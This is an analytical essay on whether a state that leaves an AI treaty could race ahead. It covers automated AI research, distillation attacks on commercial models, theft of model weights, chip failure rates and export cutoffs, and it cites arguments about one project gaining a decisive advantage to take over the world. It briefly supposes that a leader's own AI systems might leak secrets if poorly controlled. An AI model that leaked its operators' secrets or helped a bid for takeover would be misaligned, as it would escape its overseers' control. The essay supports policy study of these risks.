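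Some algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress has been worth about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this gap is inherent to how algorithms improve, AI systems doing research could discover excellent methods and still lack the computing power to use them. But the gap may instead exist because human researchers looked for methods that suited the ever-larger models their employers were building. A state with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that don't depend on larger models.

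### What happened to AI research in 2026

Cunningham and eight other economists also tested whether the feedback loop was already strong enough to sustain itself, by calculating how much an extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity. Adding one point requires algorithms to improve by roughly 15 per cent. That improvement makes new ideas harder to find, and if r is 1, keeping the same pace then takes about 15 per cent more research effort. So if the extra point makes research more than 15 per cent more productive, progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

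Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic engineers said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, but they use it to get a generous estimate. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

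The 9 per cent could easily be too high. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model, and much of the rest is computing. If research effort depends on staff in the same proportion, making them four times as productive raises total effort about 1.6-fold, which comes to 3 per cent a point.

It could also be too low for the present, because Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now helps research more than earlier points did. If the first eight of the 16 points had added nothing and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold would also drop to about 7 per cent if r were 2.1 instead of 1. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit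 that tests advanced AI, two of the paper's authors call their own choice of numbers very loose. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other measurements show AI doing more of the work without showing how much faster the research is going. Cunningham and colleagues report that:

- technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive
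- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024
- the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to running AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months
- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

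Each of these has weaknesses. People are bad at judging their own productivity, and in a 2025 trial by METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as much progress, especially when AI makes code easy to write. A share that rises 100-fold may have started close to zero. The last two items also come from companies reporting on their own products.

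Todd reviewed several kinds of evidence and concludes that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. He notes that Epoch finds its index rose faster from early 2024. This speedup began before AI could do much research by itself, so it is poor evidence for the feedback loop.

The pace of progress may be a poor warning that AI improvements have begun to amplify one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process a little like an epidemic, with a number that determines whether small improvements grow or fade as they pass from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, improvements can start to amplify one another before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as a surge in spending. After a treaty exit, rivals who judged the sprint by the quality of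 the leaver's latest public model could therefore underestimate or overestimate it.

### Why a burst of progress might fade or stay narrow

AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of its own software than others. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI researchers make one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 45 per cent. Even if that step became free, the total cost would only halve, and the other step would then limit the speed of progress. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already gets half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance can at most double its performance on that chip.

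Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to help with the bottleneck. A short sprint could coincide with a spurt or fall between two. Neither the departing state nor its rivals could therefore reliably predict the next six months of progress from the previous six.

AI's skill at AI research may also outpace its other skills. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise that kind of work millions of times. It cannot practise negotiating a ceasefire or running a shipyard as easily, and developers have little data on these tasks for it to learn from. A state could therefore end its sprint with AI that is excellent at mathematics, programming and improving its own algorithms, but only modestly better at much of what governments and armies do.

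The opposing view is that a good enough AI researcher would solve this problem too, for example by inventing methods that learn new tasks from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but think faster progress in narrow skills is more likely in the near term. Some of those skills would still be valuable to a state seeking dominance, particularly finding flaws in other countries' software.

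### Where the treaty froze AI

Leaving aside the gain from larger training runs, six months of unrestricted research would help a state far more if it began close to automating AI research than if it began far from it.

Under one treaty, the best permitted models make human researchers 40 per cent more productive, and humans still do most of the work. If research speeds up in proportion, software that used to improve threefold every year will improve about 2.2-fold in the six months after exit. That corresponds to about 5 ECI points on Epoch's trend.

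The other treaty stops AI just short of doing all the research. Suppose the departing state automates the rest in six weeks, and its software efficiency then takes a month to double for the first time, as in the table. If r is 1.2, software will be about 64 times as efficient by the end of the six months, which is worth about 27 points. If r is 0.7, it will still be about nine times as efficient, which is worth 14 points.

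In this example, whether AI has already taken over the research at the start matters more than whether r is above 1. If it has, there is a large initial burst even when r is low, while a high r adds little in six months if it hasn't. The example also assumes that experiments don't run short of chips. A shortage would reduce the gains most if AI does all the research.

People disagree about how soon AI will be able to build its own successor. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that it would happen by the end of 2028. If he is right, a treaty that froze AI at the level of 2027 would leave everyone within a year or two of that point. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the rate of growth in effective computing, which counts both chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Expert forecasters gave 8 per cent. Both groups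 were forecasting a different event from Clark's, but they thought a dramatic acceleration was further off than he did.

Treaty drafters who wanted to freeze AI safely short of self-amplifying progress could not easily tell where to stop by testing models alone. *Recursive Criticality* notes that the shift to such progress need not happen at any particular level of ability. It also depends on how quickly developers can turn one model's discoveries into the next model. Two countries with the same permitted model could therefore be at different distances from the shift.

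### Would researchers lose their skills?

A long treaty might lower the starting point if people forgot how to build advanced AI. No country has ever stopped AI research for several years, so evidence has to come from other fields. The United States made a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads until 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who knew the process had left, and the records were incomplete. Engineers spent years learning to make it again.

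AI researchers leave much better records. Their code, papers and experimental results are easy to store, and a permitted model could help a new team understand them. The skill most likely to fade is running a single training job on tens of thousands of chips, where equipment fails constantly and engineers learn from experience which warning signs matter. Many of those engineers would still be working in the same data centres after a three-year treaty, but most would have moved on or retired after 20 years.

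A ban on research would also leave easy improvements undiscovered. A team that returned after several years would have faster computers and better mathematical tools from other fields to help find them. The team could be slow for the first few months while people relearned their jobs, and then unusually productive.

Lost skills would slow every country that had obeyed the treaty, including the one that left. This slow start would give the others more time to react before the capability gap became large, though it would not directly shorten the leaving state's head start. A state planning to leave could avoid much of the delay by keeping a team in practice on permitted work or by training one in secret.

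## Would the head start grow, or would rivals copy their way back?

If a state starts its sprint six months before its rival, and the rival follows exactly the same path with equally good chips and staff, the rival stays six months behind. The capability gap is always the progress the leader has made in the past six months, so it grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when progress slows down.

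If the leader's research has run at ten times the usual pace for those six months, the gap equals five years of ordinary progress. The table tracks the two states through a surge that later ends.

| Half-year after exit | Leader's pace | Gap at the end, in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times the usual | 1 year |
| Second | 10 times the usual | 5 years |
| Third | 2 times the usual | 1 year |
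| Fourth | half the usual | 3 months |

The head start is six months in every row. The five-year gap doesn't last, because the rival goes through the same surge six months later. A leader that wanted to use its advantage would have to do so when the advantage was near its peak, without knowing when that was.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. A six-month lag now amounts to 7 or 8 points, up from about 4. Nobody has observed anything like a tenfold speedup. The website Globaia reports that METR's November 2026 assessment found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which would mean about a year of progress at the usual pace every six months. Globaia also reports that METR admitted the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

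### Leads in ideas and leads in months

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress were fairly gradual. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, so a lead of four months to three years might be enough at the faster pace.

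*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws its author's earlier argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose researchers everywhere produce 100 useful ideas a year, and the leading project has 50 that it keeps secret, which puts it six months ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, those 50 ideas put the project only 18 days ahead, and it would need 500 to stay six months ahead. Faster progress therefore shortens a lead in time if most of it is available to everyone.

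After a treaty exit, much less research would be shared. The acceleration would take place inside the departing state's data centres, and the other states would publish little if they were still obeying a ban on AI research. Kokotajlo's correction is a strong objection to the idea that one company could pull ahead of a busy, open field, but a weaker one here. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. By that he meant the ability to take over the world at some point, but not necessarily to keep control of it.

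### How far behind the followers are now

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the current lag at six and a half months. The lag may be growing. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it could reach nine months because the US government had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American developers had made their models harder to copy.

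Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been closer to the best closed ones, trailing them by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap on Epoch's index is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months rather than four, so even today a lag in months doesn't convert neatly into a gap in ability.

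The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. On the Artificial Analysis index a few weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's newest scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had released a new model in between, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, but the two results still suggest very different gaps.

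As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A government deciding how to respond to a sprint would want to know its *catch-up time*, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level. If the follower progresses at half the leader's speed, it will need a year to cover what the leader did in the past six months.

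### Why followers stay so close

Knowing that something works greatly helps rivals copy it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two examples. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had shared only limited information. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several other developers had their own versions within months, some of them trained with several times less computing power.

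Followers also learn from papers, gossip and new employees' knowledge of methods used elsewhere. But the leader gains researchers and ideas from followers too, so Epoch AI doubts that such copying could make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. If the leader were moving at ten times the usual pace, it would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in those three months.

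Reaching a given level of ability also takes less money and computing over time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that leading developers pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell to others for far less some months later. Better algorithms save more. If they cut the computing needed threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 6 × 10^25 after six months and 3 × 10^25 after a year. At the higher estimate of tenfold a year, it would take about 3 × 10^25 after six months and 10^25 after a year.

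Those savings depend on research that the follower has to do or copy. Much of that research is public today. But under a treaty that bans it, the cost would fall for the state that left the treaty and stay roughly the same for everyone else, unless the new methods leaked.

### Training on the leader's answers

The most disputed route is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leader's model has to find good solutions by trial and error, which takes enormous amounts of computing, while the follower can collect the finished solutions and train its own model to imitate them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes how DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected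 more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk, which reports the estimate, suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, since followers also gain from cheaper data, stolen secrets and news of promising techniques.

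The evidence behind such estimates is thin. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made discoveries of their own. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A distilled copy can also match the original more closely on some tasks than on others. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 7 billion parameters, the copy scored 93 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97, but only 49 per cent on difficult science questions, against R1's 72. A follower could therefore look nearly level on some tests while lacking much of the leader's ability.

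American developers are trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company hid more of its models' reasoning, blocked networks of resellers and banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. These are early figures from the company itself, and ChinaTalk quotes it as saying that it expects attackers to find ways around the measures. A customer who uses a model to write software still sees the code and the steps the model took, and can train another model on them.

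### Why a sprint could be harder to follow

Distillation works only if the follower can query the leader's model. A company has to sell access to earn money, but a government in a sprint could keep its best model inside a few guarded data centres. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work at all. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in Hindustan Times, also thinks the lag could almost double without distillation. Anthropic believes the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing gaps in its chip export controls, but the company has a commercial interest in both.

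The published lags probably understate the lead even now, because they are measured from the date a model goes on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. In a secret sprint, the leader would release no models, so rivals would have to infer its progress from intelligence reports and power use.

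A government could also put most of its country's chips into one project and move faster than any company does today. Both countries' chips are now spread over many companies and uses. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives this as one reason why five times as much computing would give the United States a lead of only three to six months.

Other differences would help the follower. The commonly cited lags are for a Chinese industry with perhaps a sixteenth of the American industry's computing. If China left a treaty and the United States had to catch up, the follower would have more computing than the leader, and nobody has measured a lag under those conditions. Secrecy would also cut the leader off from some outside ideas, since American companies read Chinese papers too. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's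 abilities into those it produces at home and those it derives from the United States. The derived abilities would change as soon as the United States changed what it did, so today's lag is a poor forecast of the lag in any other situation.

The two sides might also start from different positions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the United States would enter an agreement about seven months ahead of China. If the treaty let everyone keep their existing models, part of that lead might survive for years. If China then left, it would first have to make up those seven months of progress, which would take seven months at the usual pace or three weeks at ten times that pace.

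### Spies at human speed

A government that can't distil the leader's model can still recruit its engineers, bribe its officials and break into its networks. Kokotajlo replies that people leak and steal at human speed, even when the research they are stealing moves much faster. Suppose an agent learns of a new method and smuggles it out, engineers at home get it working, and the whole process takes four months. At the usual pace of research, the method is by then four months behind the leader's latest work. Measured in ordinary progress, it is more than three years behind if research moves ten times faster, and 33 years behind if it moves a hundred times faster.

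In a 2025 exchange with Tom Davidson of Forethought, Kokotajlo added that leaks would become rarer as AI took over the research, because fewer people would know anything worth stealing and a spy could not get a job among thousands of AI researchers in a data centre. He also expected the leader's AI to be very good at defending the leader's networks. That defence would work only as long as the leader controlled its AI systems well enough to stop them from leaking its secrets themselves.

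Davidson objected that rivals would have AI too, and that if AI can speed up invention a hundredfold, it should be able to speed up copying at least as much, because a copyist has a product or some other clue to start from. Kokotajlo replied that this held only if both sides had similarly good AI. In a scenario he had helped write, the leader got roughly a hundred times more help from its AI than a project six months behind. Davidson accepted that copying could well be too slow with a gap that large.

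How well this applies after a treaty exit depends on which models the treaty allowed. If it stopped AI development just short of automating research, the rivals' permitted models could do much of the work of understanding a stolen method, and the rivals would not be limited to human speed for long. If it stopped development much earlier, human engineers would have to do most of the copying, and Kokotajlo's argument would be strongest.

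### What one theft of the weights would transfer

His argument is about ideas, which rivals have to understand and then use in a new training run. A thief can skip both steps by stealing the *weights*, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that make up the finished model. A copy works as well as the original. If the leader has made five years of ordinary progress in six months and the result is in one model, a single theft closes the whole gap in capability as soon as the copy is running.

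Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project did not get anything comparable, because the designs they passed on did not come with the plutonium.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and would take about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. The leader could make this much harder by limiting all traffic out of the data centre. At one megabit a second, the same copy would take three months, by which time the leader might have replaced the model. A secret project with a few hundred users could accept that limit, though a company with millions of customers couldn't easily do so. An insider could still carry a copy out on a drive. Nobody has good figures on how likely a theft would be, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would presumably try much harder than it does today.

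How long a stolen model stays useful depends mainly on how many chips the thief has. If a rival five years behind steals the leader's newest model, together with the code and methods needed to build on it, and has as many chips as the leader, it can run as many AI researchers and keep up from then on. If it has a tenth as many chips, and research speed is proportional to chips, it will advance at the usual pace while the leader continues at ten times that pace. The gap will then grow by nine months every month and return to five years in less than seven months. That would take nearly nine months if the leader's extra researchers duplicated so much of one another's work that ten times as many chips made research only about three times as fast.

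A rival that had scrapped its data centres under the treaty would gain much less, because it could run only a few copies while it rebuilt. Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months.

But a stolen model could help a rival even if the rival then fell behind again. The rival could use it straight away to find and repair flaws in its own software that the leader's AI might exploit, and those repairs would keep some of their value after the model was out of date. If the leader's progress had begun to slow, even a rival with few chips would stay close for a long time. If the rival had more chips than the leader, as is likely if China left the treaty and the United States stole its model, the theft could put the rival ahead.

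## How long could a sprint last without new chips?

If a state left the treaty, the others could refuse to sell it more AI chips, or the machines and materials it needs to make its own. The MIRI draft provides for such export controls. The chips already in the state's data centres would keep running, so a cutoff can hurt a sprint only as those chips wear out, or as other countries' stocks grow and its own does not.

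### How quickly installed chips fail

The newest failure figures come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about 30 per cent of them. If each server holds eight GPUs, those faults amount to a failure rate of about 3 per cent of GPUs a year.

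The paper also estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes. If GPUs and their memory caused the same share of those failures, their annual failure rate would be about 9 per cent. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* also gives 9 per cent, based on faults during 54 days of an earlier Meta training run.

Both rates probably overstate the permanent losses, since many interruptions leave the chip usable. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, ByteDance resolved 22.7 per cent of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware. In a smaller study of 256 GPUs, restarting was enough in 73 per cent of cases.

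A cutoff could also end repairs and deliveries of spare parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. At 5 per cent a month with no repairs, only 54 per cent of the hardware would still work after a year, and 16 per cent after three years. A government that saw the cutoff coming would train its own technicians and strip broken servers for parts, so its losses should be far smaller.

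SpaceDaily reports that some investors give AI chips a useful life of only two or three years. But companies often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job more cheaply, and a state that can't buy newer chips would have no reason to retire working ones. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. The blogger Sean Goedecke points to Summit, an American supercomputer that ran more than 27,000 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, apparently without replacing all of them.

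### Standing still while others grow

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, the total stock of AI computing power will eventually grow at about the same rate. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

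In the table, a departing state and a coalition of the other states each start with 100 units of computing power. The departing state gets no new chips, while the coalition's stock doubles every nine months. The numbers are calculated from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

| Months after the cutoff | State, 3% of chips fail a year | State, 9% of chips fail a year | Coalition | Coalition's advantage (at 9%) |
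|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98 | 95 | 159 | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 97 | 91 | 252 | 2.8 times |
| 36 | 91 | 75 | 1,600 | 21 times |

Even at the higher failure rate, the state has three-quarters of its chips after three years. Nearly all of the coalition's advantage comes from its own growth, so the result depends much more on whether that growth continues than on how often chips break. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, though these signs are not statistically significant. A treaty could also limit chip production for everyone. The coalition would then have to restart the factories and build data centres before it gained anything from the cutoff.

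Any delay in imposing the cutoff would help the departing state. If the other governments argued for three months while deliveries continued at the usual pace, its stock of chips would grow by about 26 per cent. At a 9 per cent failure rate, it would take almost two and a half years to lose that many chips.

### Where other countries could cut the supply

Making an AI chip takes many steps in several countries, and a few companies dominate some of those steps. A *lithography machine* prints circuit patterns on a silicon disc called a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* reports that these machines can cost nearly $400 million each, and estimates that equipment accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new chip factory.

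The finished processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that supply it with data. Without fast enough memory, much of the processor would sit idle. The table shows who controls each main step in late 2026. The timings in the last column are rough judgements.

| Step | Who controls it | How soon a refusal would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML for the most advanced; ASML and two Japanese companies for older types | Years, if only sales of new machines stop; probably months, if repairs and spare parts stop too |
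| Leading-edge fabrication | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States well behind | Weeks, as deliveries of finished chips stop |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American company Micron | As soon as existing supplies of memory run out |
| Chip design | Mainly American companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google; Huawei in China | Years, because factories can go on making existing designs |
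| Power equipment | Manufacturers in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China | When the state runs out of sites that already have power |

Existing data centres could keep running despite these refusals. The refusals would mostly limit how many chips the state had a year or more later, and it could not quickly replace the suppliers. Building a chip factory typically takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and that assumes someone will sell the equipment.

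### If China left

China already faces a partial cutoff, because the United States and its allies don't let it buy the most advanced lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory or Nvidia's best chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they would have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's own output for the year would equal 23 million H100s.

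Memory limits Huawei more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips rely on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and another 80,000 on memory smuggled in 2026. About 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The other 750,000 use a slower type of memory, which suits only some kinds of work. A complete cutoff of foreign memory would therefore have left Huawei with about a third fewer chips this year. The remaining 990,000 or so would equal about 500,000 H100s, at roughly half an H100 each.

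That might still be enough to replace the chips that fail. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smuggled chips equal to about 660,000 H100s made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. This implies a total of about 2 million, or about 3 million with Huawei's 2026 output added. At a 9 per cent failure rate, China would lose the equivalent of 270,000 H100s a year and gain 500,000 from domestic production. Its stock would grow slowly during a sprint even if nobody sold it any chips, although the rest of the world's would grow much faster.

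The Chinese government could also order factories to prioritize AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processor dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. But the dies would be of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly, but Epoch AI still expects that the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM in 2028 will equal only about a million H100s, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also assumes it takes about five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip that uses it, so an emergency order on the day of exit would do almost nothing for a six-month sprint.

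China's factories would have more trouble if they could no longer get parts and repairs for their foreign machines. SMIC prints its best chips with older lithography machines and fits only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030. American Affairs (2026) reports that replacing foreign chipmaking equipment has become Beijing's top industrial priority, so this weakness may shrink if a treaty lasts long enough.

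Chinese companies rent part of China's computing supply from data centres abroad, and the owners could close those accounts within a day of China leaving the treaty. The rentals are generally legal, and Epoch AI does not count these chips in its smuggling estimates.

The chips in China may also be less useful than one would expect from the totals. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers failed to complete the run. But a sprint would not need all of China's chips to work together. The Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At half speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run.

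### If the United States left

The United States would begin with a much larger stock of chips than China. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026.

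If those shares still held when the United States left, and everyone else's stock kept doubling every nine months, the others would need about 11 months to overtake a United States that was cut off from new chips and whose existing chips had a 9 per cent failure rate. If the others also received all the new chips that would have gone to the United States, that would fall to about four and a half months. But they would struggle to find enough buildings and electricity for so many chips, so overtaking would probably take closer to a year or longer.

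The United States has a large stock of chips but relies heavily on foreign factories for new ones. American companies design most of the best chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Micron is American but makes most of its memory in Asia. TSMC and Intel make advanced chips in Arizona, but the United States still has far too little capacity to replace its imports. The Semiconductor Industry Association projects that planned investments would give the country almost 30 per cent of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres, but only by 2032, according to Ahram Online's *America’s Many Chip Vulnerabilities*.

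Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together could therefore stop most of America's supply of new AI chips, but it would be hard to do so without damaging their own industries. TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, and for that reason AI Futures Project places it within America's sphere of influence. Chip factories everywhere use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that it builds in California. If Washington responded by stopping those exports, the coalition's stock of AI chips might not keep doubling.

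Security ties would make them even more reluctant. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are American allies, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and perhaps on American help if China attacks. A Taiwanese government would join China in an embargo against the United States only if it were extremely frightened of American AI. Fear of losing control of superintelligence might be enough, but a complete and immediate cutoff seems unlikely. More plausibly, South Korea or the Netherlands might delay deliveries or refuse new orders while trying to bring Washington back into the treaty.

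China could add pressure through its supply of much simpler chips. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), by a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that the world could become heavily reliant on Chinese makers of older chips, which most electronic devices need. An American company could have all the GPUs for a new data centre and still be waiting for a cheap chip for the power supplies. The commission notes that such dependence can take years to undo. China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

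### Months of software, years of hardware

A chip cutoff would hardly affect the fastest kind of sprint. In one of the earlier examples, software became 64 times as efficient in the six months after exit. If 5 per cent of the state's chips had failed by then, its effective computing (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would be about 61 times its starting level. A coalition that started with the same stock of chips, and whose software had not improved, would have 1.6 times its starting level.

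If the same 64-fold improvement took three years, the state's effective computing would rise about 48-fold, while the coalition's stock of chips would grow 16-fold. The coalition would still be behind if it kept obeying the ban on AI research. But it could catch up by making its software only three times as efficient, which is about one year's progress at the rate the MIRI draft assumes. A cutoff could therefore decide the outcome of a three-year sprint, provided that the coalition also copied the state's methods or resumed AI research.

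The cutoff would matter sooner if research slowed for lack of chips to run experiments. It would matter most if the state needed far more chips to gain power from its AI, for instance to run millions of AI workers or control large numbers of robots. The state could first take chips from companies that use them for advertising or online shopping. Once it had taken those, it would need new chips, and without foreign suppliers it might also need new factories.

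Advanced AI might shorten that wait by helping engineers build the missing machines. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers a new way of making chips that doesn't need today's huge factories, but calls it speculative. Even with a perfect design, a state would have to build the equipment, find the materials and learn to make chips with few defects. A cutoff would probably still give the other states a good deal of time.

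### Stockpiling before exit

A government that planned to leave could stockpile chips, memory and spare parts while others were still willing to sell. In 2024, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last few months before American controls on it took effect, according to Epoch AI. That was enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. A few months of buying helped keep production going for about two years.

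Finished chips would be more useful in a short sprint than memory or factory equipment, because they can be used immediately. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that importing 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. China received far fewer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that Nvidia considers itself effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market, partly because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Nvidia's chips only abroad. But if the United States relaxed its export controls to persuade China to sign a treaty, it could also supply the chips for a later sprint.

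Storing chips for years is wasteful while newer ones keep improving. At recent growth rates, a generation of Nvidia chips makes up less than half of all installed Nvidia computing power about four years after its launch, according to Epoch AI. A state would do better to use the chips in ordinary data centres and earn money from them until it left the treaty. Other governments would see a country building AI services for its hospitals and banks, which the treaty allows, and could not easily tell whether it also planned a sprint.

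### Putting the chips under international control

Under the MIRI draft, governments would try to prevent hidden stockpiles by finding existing chips, moving them into monitored facilities and tracking new ones from the factory. They would look for missing chips by combining sales records, power use, whistleblowers' reports and short-notice inspections. According to *The Closing Window*, tracking new chips should be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, because so few factories make them.

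Past chip smuggling shows how much governments could miss. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. The gap between those figures, about 1.3 million, is larger than the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Customs records can provide leads. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

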